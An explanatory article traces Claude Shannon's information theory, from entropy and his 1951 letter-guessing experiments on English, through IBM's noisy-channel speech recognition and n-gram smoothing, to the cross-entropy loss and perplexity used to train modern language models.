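# Claude Shannon's information theory and its influence on AI and language models

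## What did Shannon discover about predicting English?

Information theory is the mathematics of how much data it takes to record a message and how reliably people can send it over an imperfect line. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948. His theory treats a source of messages as a process that picks one symbol after another according to probabilities, and written English was one of his main examples. In 1951 he measured how well a person can guess the next letter of an unfamiliar passage. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a version of the same exercise, in which they assign probabilities to the next piece of a text given what comes before it.

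### A message is a choice from a set

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, began with the problem of reproducing at one point a message selected at another, which is common to telegraphy, telephony and television. Messages usually mean something, but Shannon wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem," because a system has to work for every message its users might choose. A telegraph company, for example, does not know in advance what its customers will send. The designer needs to know which messages are possible and how likely each one is, and a birthday greeting carries as much information as a declaration of war if the two are equally probable.

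If a sender picks one of eight equally likely messages, three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, and three is the base-2 logarithm of eight. Each answer is one bit, short for "binary digit", a word Shannon credited to his colleague J. W. Tukey. When the chances are unequal, an event with probability p has a code length of −log₂ p bits, so likely events take fewer bits to record than unlikely ones.

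Take a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads has a code length of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits. Weight each by how often it happens and the average comes to about 0.47 bits per toss, against exactly 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin with two heads. Shannon named this average the entropy, after the quantity in physics with the same formula:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon proved that his formula for entropy is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that satisfies three conditions he thought reasonable for a measure of uncertainty. He added that his theory did not need this proof, and that the real justification for the definition was its consequences.

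The first result was the noiseless coding theorem, which covers lines that make no errors. For a source with entropy H per symbol, there is always a code that records long messages in as close to H binary digits per symbol as anyone likes, and no code from which the receiver can recover the message uses fewer than H on average. Shannon illustrated it with a source that emits A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A plain code uses two digits for every letter. If A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111, the average falls to 1.75 digits, which is exactly the entropy. When the probabilities are not all powers of one half, the sender can code blocks of N symbols together, which reduces the waste from rounding up to whole digits to less than 1/N of a digit per symbol. Longer blocks cause more delay, because the sender has to wait for each block to fill.

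The theorem ties economy to prediction. Nobody can assign the short codes without knowing the probabilities, and anything that sharpens the probabilities shortens the message. In English the preceding letters sharpen them a great deal: after a Q, a U is nearly certain. Shannon therefore defined Fₙ, the entropy of a letter when the n−1 letters before it are known:

Fₙ = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

Here b runs over every possible block of n−1 letters and j over every letter that might come next. Fₙ never rises as n grows, because extra context cannot make an ideal predictor worse, and it approaches the entropy rate. Redundancy is the share of a text that the statistical structure of the language fixes. It equals one minus the ratio of the entropy rate to the maximum possible entropy. In 1948 Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 50%, counting structure over distances of up to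 about eight letters. One of his checks was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If the person can restore the passage with half the letters missing, the redundancy is above 50%.

### Imitating English with a book and some patience

Shannon also printed samples to show that a random process could represent a language. With 27 equally likely symbols (the letters and a space), he got strings like XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ. When each letter depended on the two before it, the output became pronounceable: IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT. He then used whole words, with each word following the previous one about as often as it does in real English, and got THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER.

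Such a generator is now called an n-gram model. It predicts the next letter or word from the n−1 before it, using counts from a body of text. Andrei Markov, the Russian mathematician after whom these processes are named, made similar counts in 1913. American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013) recounts that he went through 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* and found 1,104 pairs of adjacent vowels, compared with the roughly 3,731 expected if the letters were independent.

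Shannon made the simplest samples with a book of random numbers and a table of letter frequencies. For the rest, he opened a book at random, picked a letter and wrote it down. Then he turned to another page, read until he met that letter, and wrote down the one after it. He looked for this new letter on yet another page, and so on. The result follows the letter-pair frequencies of English without anyone having to compile them, and the method works just as well for words.

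Shannon noticed that his samples resemble English over about twice the range used to construct them. The word-pair sample contains a ten-word run, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", that could appear in an ordinary sentence. He concluded that a sufficiently complex random process would represent a source satisfactorily. He was judging the samples by eye, and he did not go on to three-word sequences. That would have meant searching through books for a particular pair of words at every step, and he wrote that "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage."

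More labor would not have solved the problem, though. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, imagines Shannon with the whole internet as his bookshelf and notes that reasonable short phrases would still be missing. When Williamson wrote, Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna". A model that relies on raw counts gives such a phrase a probability of zero. These gaps become more common as the context gets longer, and the entropy rate is defined in terms of long contexts.

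### The guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon first estimated the entropy of English from published frequency tables. If all 27 symbols are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 27, or 4.76 bits per symbol. Letter frequencies reduce it to 4.03, letter pairs to 3.32 and triples to about 3.1. The last figure is less reliable because his table left out triples that span two words, and he had to account for them with a rough formula. He had no tables for longer sequences, but word frequencies gave him an estimate of 2.14 bits. That estimate still ignores how one word helps predict the next.

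Shannon argued that anyone who speaks English already has an enormous knowledge of its statistics, through familiar words, idioms, clichés and grammar. So he asked a person to guess a passage letter by letter, and told them the correct letter after each guess. In a passage that begins THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT, the subject correctly guessed 89 of 129 symbols, or 69%. The mistakes fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

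Meaning affects how well people can predict text, even though the definition of entropy does not refer to it. A reader who understands that a lamp is standing on a desk is better at guessing what comes next than one who does not. Shannon's estimate of entropy includes whatever understanding contributes to prediction, and he did not need to separate it from spelling or grammar.

He wrote each result down as a "reduced text", with a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one. For THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY the record runs:

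`----ROO------NOT-V---`

Shannon argued that the reduced text keeps all the information in the original passage, even though dashes have replaced most of the letters. He imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guess as the subject in every situation. The twin sees only the reduced text and guesses the first letter. If the text shows a dash, the guess is right, because the subject guessed the same letter and was right. If it shows a letter, the guess is wrong and the printed letter is the correct one. Either way, the twin now knows the first letter and has the same information the subject had before guessing the second. By repeating this process, the twin can recover the whole passage.

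If each guess depends only on a limited number of preceding letters, the subject could in principle replace the twin with a list giving the guess for every possible context. Or the sender and receiver could each have a copy of the same predicting machine, and only the reduced text would need to be sent. Any predictor that always makes the same predictions from the same context can therefore be used for lossless compression, which stores a text in fewer bits and recovers it exactly.

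In a second version of the game, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. Of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first try, 8 on the second and 3 on the third; only 8 took more than five. The passage opens THERE IS NO REVERSE ON A MOTORCYCLE, and the first letter of REVERSE took fifteen tries. The twin argument still holds, because a twin who is told "fifteen" can make fifteen guesses and keep the last. But this record is a string of numbers, mostly 1s, which makes its entropy easy to estimate.

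### From guesses to bits

Let qᵢ be the fraction of letters that the guesser gets on try number i. An ideal guesser names letters in order of probability, the likeliest first. For such a guesser Shannon proved that

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ Fₙ ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound, on the right-hand side, is easier to justify, and it holds even for bad guessers. The numbers determine the whole text, so the text cannot have more entropy than the numbers do, and numbers with these frequencies have an entropy of at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

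The left-hand side is the least uncertainty that could have produced the same guesses. To derive it, Shannon pictured the values of q as a row of bars of decreasing height and cut the row into horizontal slabs. A slab i bars wide represents places in the text where i letters are equally likely and all others are impossible, so identifying the letter there takes log₂ i bits.

His own illustration has q equal to 0.6 for the first guess, 0.2 for the second, 0.05 for the third and fourth, and 0.025 for the fifth to the eighth. It slices up like this:

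| Equally likely letters | Share of the text | Bits needed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 × (0.05 − 0.025) = 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to a lower bound of 1.10 bits, and the upper-bound formula gives 1.87 for the same eight numbers. The bounds differ because the tally of guesses mixes easy positions with hard ones. If every letter were equally hard to guess, the entropy would be 1.87 bits. If 40% of the letters were certain and a fifth were equally likely to be any of eight letters, it would be 1.10. Mahoney notes in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that neither case fits English, where the first letter of a word is plainly harder to guess than the rest, so the true entropy should lie between the two bounds.

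For the main experiment Shannon took 100 random samples of fifteen letters from one book, Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject guessed each sample from its first letter onward, with frequency tables and a dictionary to hand. A similar test supplied 100 letters of context. Some of the results, with the first two rows calculated from frequency tables instead of guesses:

| Letters already known | Right on first guess (%) | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
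|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 66 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With 100 letters of context, English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon put this at about one bit, with a redundancy of roughly 75%. He also had a subject guess backward, naming the letter before the ones already known. This feels much harder, though in theory the entropy is the same in both directions. The subject got 66 of 101 letters right on the first try, compared with 70 going forward.

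### How far to trust 0.6 and 1.3

Shannon's sample was tiny, and the error this caused is visible in his results. True entropy cannot go up when the reader knows more, yet his upper bound rises from 2.2 bits with five letters known to 2.8 with six, then falls to 1.8 with seven. He acknowledged considerable sampling error and smoothed his counts to reduce it, but smoothing also affects the bounds. Mahoney reworked the 100-letter test and got bounds of 0.65 and 1.24 from the raw counts, but 0.68 and 1.43 after smoothing them in his own way. According to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996), Frederick Jelinek, later a leading figure in speech recognition, thought the text was "much too short" for the estimates to settle. The text also came from a single biography, and Shannon found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess.

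The lower figure has a deeper problem because its proof assumes an ideal guesser, and people are not ideal. Imperfect guessing can push the result above the true entropy. Someone who guessed letters at random, for example, would need each number of tries equally often, and the formula would then give a "lower bound" of 4.76 bits for English, which is far too high. Shannon knew this, but replied that by some rough calculations the slack in the formula more than made up for human error. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King called the figure a "lower bound to an upper bound", as Teahan and Cleary report. That seems right, since 0.6 is not a true lower bound, although 1.3 is a true upper bound, give or take the sampling error.

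Cover and King also modified Shannon's guessing game. A correct guess shows which letter a person thinks is most likely but not how confident they are, so Cover and King had subjects divide their capital among the 27 symbols at each step. Betting a share b on the letter that turns up is equivalent to giving it probability b, and therefore a code length of −log₂ b bits. The average code length over the passage is an upper bound on the entropy, and the experimenters could calculate it from how fast the subject's capital grew. Twelve people bet on 75 letters from the same Jefferson biography. Their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits, and a weighted combination of their bets gave 1.25. The agreement with Shannon is encouraging, though 75 letters is also a small sample. Mahoney adds that people tend to bet too much on unlikely outcomes, which would make these estimates too high.

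Much more data arrived with Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. They put Shannon's game on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Shannon had about 1,600, all of them, by an account the three researchers cite, from his wife. (His paper thanks both Mary Shannon and a colleague, B. M. Oliver, for help with the experiments.)

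They had enough data to draw small samples from it and test how sample size affects the estimate. Samples of 100 sessions gave an average ceiling of 1.34 bits, with most samples falling between 1.12 and 1.47. With 1,000 sessions, the average settled at 1.41. The small samples gave lower estimates because they miss rare events that add to the entropy, such as a letter that takes twenty tries. Shannon's ceiling of 1.3 bits may therefore be too low for his own subject.

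Ren and colleagues prefer a lower estimate of 1.22 bits, which they got by keeping only the 1,000 best sessions. They argue that entropy measures how predictable a text is at best, so careless guessers should not count. But picking sessions by score also favors easy sentences and lucky guesses, and participants could have looked the sentences up online. The 1.41 estimate is safer because it includes everyone. Both estimates are within about a tenth of a bit of Shannon's upper bound, even though the repetition was more than a hundred times larger and used different readers and a different kind of prose. Some smaller experiments had given higher estimates, around 1.6 bits.

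All these figures depend on how much context the reader has, and the entropy rate is a limit over unlimited context. Shannon warned that redundancy might be even higher when measured over paragraphs and chapters, and that the figures would then depend more on the kind of text. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reexamined the 1951 data and argued that they fit a curve that keeps falling toward zero, roughly as one over the square root of the context length. Ren and colleagues could not rule that out from their own results. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports measurements with language models that lie within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and, for web text, are still decreasing slowly at 10,000.

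## How did Shannon's ideas reach early AI and speech recognition?

Shannon presented the statistics of English to psychologists and anthropologists before he published his guessing experiments. In March 1950 he was a guest at the seventh of the ten Macy conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The regulars included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider spoke about how much distortion speech can take before listeners stop understanding it, and the discussion moved on to emotional tone and the speech of parrots. Shannon's talk, *The Redundancy of English*, shifted the discussion back toward the engineers, according to *The Macy Conferences*, a summary by the American Society for Cybernetics.

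That September Shannon was a major participant in a four-day conference on information theory in London. Alan Turing was not on the program, but Hodges, in *Conference on Information theory*, records that Turing joined in the discussion of machine intelligence. So Shannon was among several of the people thinking hardest about machine intelligence, but it is less clear whether they took much from his work on English. When the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions at all ten Macy conferences by topic, he put four under information theory and 17 under logic machines as models of the brain and the computer.

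### Shannon's plans for Dartmouth

In August 1955 Shannon helped write the funding request that gave artificial intelligence its name, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The four applicants asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to support a ten-man study the following summer, and each described what he wanted to work on.

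Shannon wanted to apply information theory to computers and models of the brain. His 1948 theory also covered the noisy channel, which alters a message on its way to a receiver, who must infer the original. Every such channel has a capacity in bits per second. If a source produces information more slowly than that, a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired by adding redundancy, which the receiver uses to correct them. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, notes that this requires complicated coding and a long delay.

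Shannon saw the same problem in a computer built from parts that sometimes fail. Suppose a relay gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. If three relays do the same job and the machine takes a majority vote, the result is wrong only about three times in 10,000, provided the relays fail independently and the vote itself is reliable. Von Neumann had studied the problem for one type of logic element, and Shannon and Edward Moore for relays. Shannon now wanted something like a channel capacity for computing, with sharper limits on how much redundancy a reliable machine needs.

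Shannon also proposed developing brain models alongside the environments they had to operate in. He preferred to begin with an environment that was "neither hostile (merely indifferent) nor complex", describe it mathematically, design a model that could adapt to it, and then make both a little more complex. Researchers tended instead to imagine machines proving theorems or playing chess.

Neither plan involved predicting text. Language was John McCarthy's subject, and he approached it through logic. He hoped to construct an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress, and in which arguments that are short in English would also be short. The joint part of the proposal likewise contains the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Shannon was a founder of AI, but the proposal did not include his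 statistical work on English.

He was also wary of people who stretched his theory. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked in an editorial whether its members should branch out into management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon answered in March 1956 with "The Bandwagon", which Soni and Goodman (2017) quote at length in *A Mind at Play*. He wrote that information theory had "certainly been sold, if not oversold", and that its core was a branch of mathematics that did not automatically apply to the social sciences. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful elsewhere, but said that applying them would take "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", not just borrowing words like entropy.

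### Machines that read and listen

Engineers who built recognition machines had a more concrete reason to care about probabilities, because the marks and sounds their machines received were often ambiguous. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered characters corrupted by poor printing or electrical noise. The designer sets a penalty for each kind of mistake. A bank might set a much higher penalty for a wrong digit in an amount than for a wrong letter in a name. The best system is the one with the lowest expected penalty.

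If all mistakes are equally serious, this means multiplying how common each character is by how likely it would be to produce the observed mark, and choosing the character with the highest product. Chow also allowed the machine to reject a doubtful character. He derived mathematically the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate, and worked through examples with two kinds of noise. Chow's reader resembles Shannon's receiver, since both have to infer an original from a damaged copy. But Chow framed the problem in statistical decision theory, which has its own history, so the resemblance alone does not establish that he got the idea from Shannon.

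A speech recognizer at University College London drew explicitly on Shannon's ideas. The phonetician Dennis Fry explained the theory behind it in *Theoretical Aspects of Mechanical Speech Recognition* (1959). English has about 40 phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, and the same phoneme can sound very different between speakers. One person's "line" may sound just like another person's "lane". Listeners still make very few mistakes, and Fry argued that this is because they know which sounds, words and sentences are likely to follow one another. He described speech as a random process with high redundancy, and cited Shannon's method of demonstrating what people know about their language.

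Fry's colleague Peter Denes built the machine and described it in *The design and operation of the mechanical speech recognizer* (Denes, 1959). It analyzed the frequencies in the incoming sound and compared them with stored patterns. It also stored linguistic statistics and kept track of the sequence of phonemes, so it could use both what a sound resembled and what was likely to come next. An automatic typewriter printed the result. The machine handled only four vowels and nine consonants, but it recognized more phonemes correctly with the statistics than without them.

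This device applied Shannon's point about context on a very small scale. But if it chose the wrong phoneme, it then used the wrong statistics for the next one. Fry thought that turning speech into typescript was probably the most remote use for a recognizer, and possibly the least fruitful.

### Colorless green ideas

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the idea that statistics could explain grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He wrote that it was fair to assume no one had ever used either sentence, or any part of either, in English conversation, so any statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English. Yet English speakers can tell that the first is grammatical, though it makes no sense, and that the second is not.

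Chomsky had other arguments besides this odd pair. People constantly understand sentences they have never met, and can tell whether they are well formed. A record of past sentences, however long, does not explain how they do it. Frequencies also reflect many things besides grammar. Manning (2002), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, gives Chomsky's example that "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio", for no linguistic reason. Chomsky wanted to describe the knowledge in a speaker's mind, and by 1969 he was calling the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. Manning writes that Chomsky's remarks ended interest in probabilistic approaches to syntax.

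A model gives an unseen sentence a probability of zero only if it relies on raw counts. The statistician I. J. Good published a better method in 1953, which he credited to Turing. It sets aside some probability for events that have not happened yet, and estimates how much from the number of events that have happened exactly once. If a tenth of the words in a sample occur only once, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the next word will be new.

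Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), tried a statistical model on Chomsky's own sentences. The model predicts each word from the one before it, but goes through 16 hidden classes instead of counting word pairs directly:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

Here x is the current word, y is the next word and the sum runs over the classes c. Training might lead the model to treat "green" much like other adjectives. If nouns such as "ideas" often follow them, "green ideas" gets a reasonable probability even if the two words never appear together in the training text. The model also has far fewer numbers to learn. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while the 16-class model needs about 320,000 numbers.

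Pereira trained the model on newspaper text. The model gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order, a difference in code length of nearly 18 bits. This refutes the claim that a statistical model must rank the two sentences equally.

Probability is still not a test of grammar, because each additional word usually makes a sentence less probable, so a long grammatical sentence can easily score below a short ungrammatical one. Pereira's model also uses only the previous word to predict the next. In "The ideas in the book are green", the verb is plural because of "ideas", but the model predicts "are" from "book" alone. Chomsky was right that grammar involves structure that tables of neighboring words don't capture. Pereira and Manning both argue for statistical models with hidden structure, which seems a better answer to Chomsky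 than a longer table. Scoring two sentences also cannot settle how people acquire their knowledge of grammar.

### Speech as a noisy channel

IBM began serious work on speech recognition in 1972. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek recalls that the company feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a lot of computing power.

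Josef Raviv was the new group's first manager. Language Log's *Noisily channeling Claude Shannon* traces an early use of the noisy channel for correcting text to a paper Raviv published in 1967. He had worked on machines that read English legal text and names in several typefaces by combining measurements of each character with evidence from the characters around it. Frederick Jelinek came to work for him for the summer, and took over as manager when Raviv left to run IBM's center in Haifa.

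Jelinek had studied information theory at MIT, where Shannon taught. He didn't dare approach Shannon, so he asked Robert Fano, another founder of the field, to supervise his thesis. He later sat in on Chomsky's lectures with his wife and almost switched to linguistics, but Fano insisted that he finish his doctorate first. His IBM colleague Lalit Bahl had also written a thesis in information theory. Jelinek says it was "no wonder" that they immediately thought of speech recognition as a noisy channel. His account is much firmer evidence that Shannon's ideas influenced speech recognition than a shared conference or a similar formula would be.

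In their version, the speaker chooses a string of words W. Speaking the words and processing the recording turn them into a string of acoustic symbols A, with one symbol from an alphabet of 200 for every hundredth of a second. The recognizer has to find the most probable words given those symbols. By Bayes' rule,

P(W | A) = P(A | W) P(W) / P(A)

The recording is the same whichever words the recognizer considers, so P(A) makes no difference to the choice. The recognizer therefore picks

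Ŵ = arg max P(A | W) P(W)

where "arg max" means the W that gives the highest value. P(A | W) is the acoustic model, which measures how likely the words are to produce those sounds. P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words in the first place, and the IBM group named it the language model. "Two ships" and "too ships" sound identical, for example, so only the language model can tell them apart. In Shannon's terms, the recognizer looks for the words that give the shortest total code length, with one part for the words and another for the sounds given the words.

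This formula compares whole strings rather than settling one phoneme at a time, so later words can change the interpretation of earlier ones. But a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ ten-word strings, which is too many to check. For the search, the group adapted a method that Andrew Viterbi had published in 1967. It works through the recording in order and discards a partial answer when it has found a better one. Bahl developed an alternative based on an algorithm that engineers used to decode messages from noisy lines, so some of the group's methods came from information theory, as the diagram had.

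### Seven choices against two

The group's first task used an artificial language, the New Raleigh grammar, which generated sentences such as "Each distant town disturbed the telephone during the purpose." Because the researchers had written the grammar, they knew the exact probability of every sentence, so they could concentrate on the sounds.

ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had started a rival project in 1971, with Licklider among its main backers. Its participants measured the difficulty of their task by averaging the number of possible words at each point in their grammar. This average can be misleading. If a language alternates between one possible word and 100 equally likely words, the average is about 50, but each pair of words has only 100 possibilities, the same as if there were ten choices for each word.

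Jelinek's group used perplexity instead, which is two raised to the entropy in bits:

PP = 2ᴴ

With H measured per word, perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices at each step, which is 10 in the example. The New Raleigh grammar had a perplexity of about 7, or 2.8 bits per word, and the ARPA project's Resource Management grammar had a perplexity of 2, or one bit per word. By this measure IBM had the harder task. Jelinek, who was comparing his own project with a competitor's, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't account for how similar the words sound.

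Most ARPA teams relied on templates and handwritten rules, but Jim and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, used statistics, as IBM did. They based their Dragon system on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of states that nobody observes directly. Jelinek considered Dragon clearly the best of the ARPA recognizers, and IBM later hired the Bakers.

### What to do about unseen words

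Around 1978 the group moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause between words, and the researchers trained the system, Tangora, separately for each person. For these sentences, nobody knew the true value of P(W). Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did.

At the suggestion of their colleague John Cocke, they predicted each word from trigrams, the three-word sequences that Shannon had found too laborious in 1948. Computers could now do the counting. If C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text, the simplest estimate is

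f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = C(w₁, w₂, w₃) / C(w₁, w₂)

A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, and most of them will never appear in the training text. The language model multiplies its trigram estimates together, so a single unseen trigram with an estimate of zero gives the whole sentence a probability of zero. Chomsky's objection was now a practical problem, because the recognizer would get any such sentence wrong, however clear the recording.

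The solution was smoothing, which moves some probability from what the training text contains to what it lacks. The IBM group began by mixing estimates from three lengths of context:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ are never negative and add up to one. Suppose they are 0.6 for the previous two words, 0.3 for the last word alone and 0.1 for the word's overall frequency. If a word has never followed the previous two words together, but follows the last one 1% of the time and makes up 0.1% of the text, its probability is 0 + 0.003 + 0.0001, or 0.0031. The weights have to be estimated from text left out of the original counts. Otherwise the longest context would always look best, because its counts fit the text they came from most closely.

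Slava Katz later improved on this with a method that used Good and Turing's estimates and fell back on shorter contexts when the longer ones were too rare. But the group still thought trigrams were crude, and Jelinek says they were "sure" that using grammar properly would do better. In 1987 they commissioned a large collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure, so that a model could learn grammar from data. Taking account of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech did not improve the predictions as they had hoped. Decision trees, which sort contexts using a series of questions, did help, but Jelinek thought the gain was not worth the complication, especially once the Internet had made huge amounts of text available for counting.

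## Why are language models trained with Shannon's measure?

IBM's language model was a table of trigram counts. A modern model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Both assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, and engineers judge both by the average code length those probabilities give real text.

### The price of wrong probabilities

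Suppose a source produces symbols with true probabilities p, but somebody designs a code for it using different probabilities q. Symbol i then costs −log₂ qᵢ bits, although it still turns up with frequency pᵢ. The average cost is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Take again the bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, with its entropy of 0.47 bits. A designer who thinks the coin is fair pays 1 bit per toss, and one who thinks it lands heads 99 times in 100 pays 0.68. Separating the source's entropy from the rest gives

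H(p, q) = H(p) + Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of bits per symbol wasted by using the wrong probabilities. It is 0.53 for the first designer and 0.21 for the second. It can never be negative, because the natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. Putting x = qᵢ/pᵢ shows that the divergence is at least Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The divergence is zero only when q equals p.

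Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, but a long sample of real text is enough to estimate a model's cross-entropy. The entropy of English doesn't depend on the model, so a model with a lower cross-entropy must be closer to the true probabilities.

Cross-entropy also penalizes overconfidence, which a count of correct guesses does not measure. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) looked for systematic errors of this kind in 45 public models and found that correcting the models' probabilities after training reduced cross-entropy by less than 0.34%.

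### Shannon's three-letter language

Shannon's 1948 paper includes a tiny artificial language whose true probabilities are known. It has three letters, A, B and C. A is followed by B four-fifths of the time and by C otherwise. B is equally likely to be followed by A or another B. C is followed by A half the time, by B two-fifths of the time and by another C one-tenth of the time. In the long run, A makes up 9/27 of the text, B 16/27 and C 2/27.

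| What the model uses | Bits per letter | Bits wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a third for each letter) | 1.585 | 0.651 |
| Letter frequencies | 1.254 | 0.320 |
| The true probabilities after each letter | 0.934 | 0 |

The last row averages the uncertainty about the next letter, weighted by how common each current letter is. That uncertainty is 0.722 bits after A, 1 bit after B and 1.361 bits after C. No model can average less than 0.934 bits, even if it is larger or uses a longer context, because the next letter depends only on the current one and the rest is chance.

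### One training step

Nobody can write down the true probabilities for English, so a neural network has to learn them from examples. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and output a probability for every token that might come next. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

Suppose the training text contains "the cat sat on the mat", and the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.05 after the first five words. The loss is −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect this loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. If the probability of "mat" rises to 0.06, the loss falls to 4.06 bits. In practice, each step uses the average loss over predictions at every position in many passages.

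The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The passage's code length is the negative logarithm of that probability, which equals the sum of the losses on its tokens. Training a model to predict one token at a time therefore also trains it to model whole texts.

Williamson shows what a small transformer trained on Shakespeare wrote at different stages. After 200 steps the output was gibberish. After 1,000 it included "To be or nothing are good men", and after 2,400 it was a passable imitation. Shannon's samples improved in a similar way, but he had to collect new statistics for each one.

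A table of n-gram counts has a separate entry for every context, so what it records about "tickled a hedgehog" doesn't help with "tickled an echidna". Smoothing only falls back on shorter contexts. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable counts for long contexts would require an impossible amount of text.

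A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers and processes every context with the same weights. If "hedgehog" and "echidna" end up with similar numbers, training on sentences about one also improves predictions about the other. Pereira's model did this on a small scale with 16 hidden classes. A transformer can also combine information from thousands of earlier tokens, even though it has almost certainly never processed that exact sequence before.

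### From nats per token to bits per character

Training software usually reports the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, and per token. Shannon's estimates for English are in bits per character. To convert a loss of 2.4 nats per token, divide by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, to get 3.46 bits per token. Scheibner and colleagues found an average of 4.79 characters per token when they ran web text through OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At that rate,

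2.4 / (0.693 × 4.79) ≈ 0.72 bits per character

The same 2.4 nats would be 0.88 bits per character for a collection of poems with only 3.93 characters per token. So losses per token can't be compared between models or kinds of text when the tokens differ in length. The comparison with Shannon is also a little rough, because he used 27 symbols, while modern measurements include capitals, digits and punctuation.

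### Did the loss come from Shannon?

Statisticians had another way to arrive at the same loss. In the 1920s, well before Shannon's paper, the British statistician Ronald Fisher championed maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that would have made the observed data most probable. For a text of T tokens, that means maximizing the product of the probabilities the model gives them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by −T gives

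L = −(1/T) Σ log q(token | preceding tokens)

Cross-entropy is the average code length of the text. The weights that maximize the likelihood of the training text are the ones that minimize the cross-entropy on it, so someone who had never heard of Shannon could have come up with this loss. Williamson introduces it by starting from the idea of making samples of real text more likely, then takes the negative logarithm for convenience, and only then points out the connection with Shannon's entropy. IBM's trigram fractions, before smoothing, were also maximum likelihood estimates.

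The case that this training method descends from Shannon's work rests on the task and the measure of success. Shannon studied next-letter prediction, and Jelinek's group of information theorists evaluated their models by perplexity. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published an influential neural language model. They trained it by maximizing likelihood and used perplexity to compare it with n-gram models, so their work combined methods from statistics and information theory.

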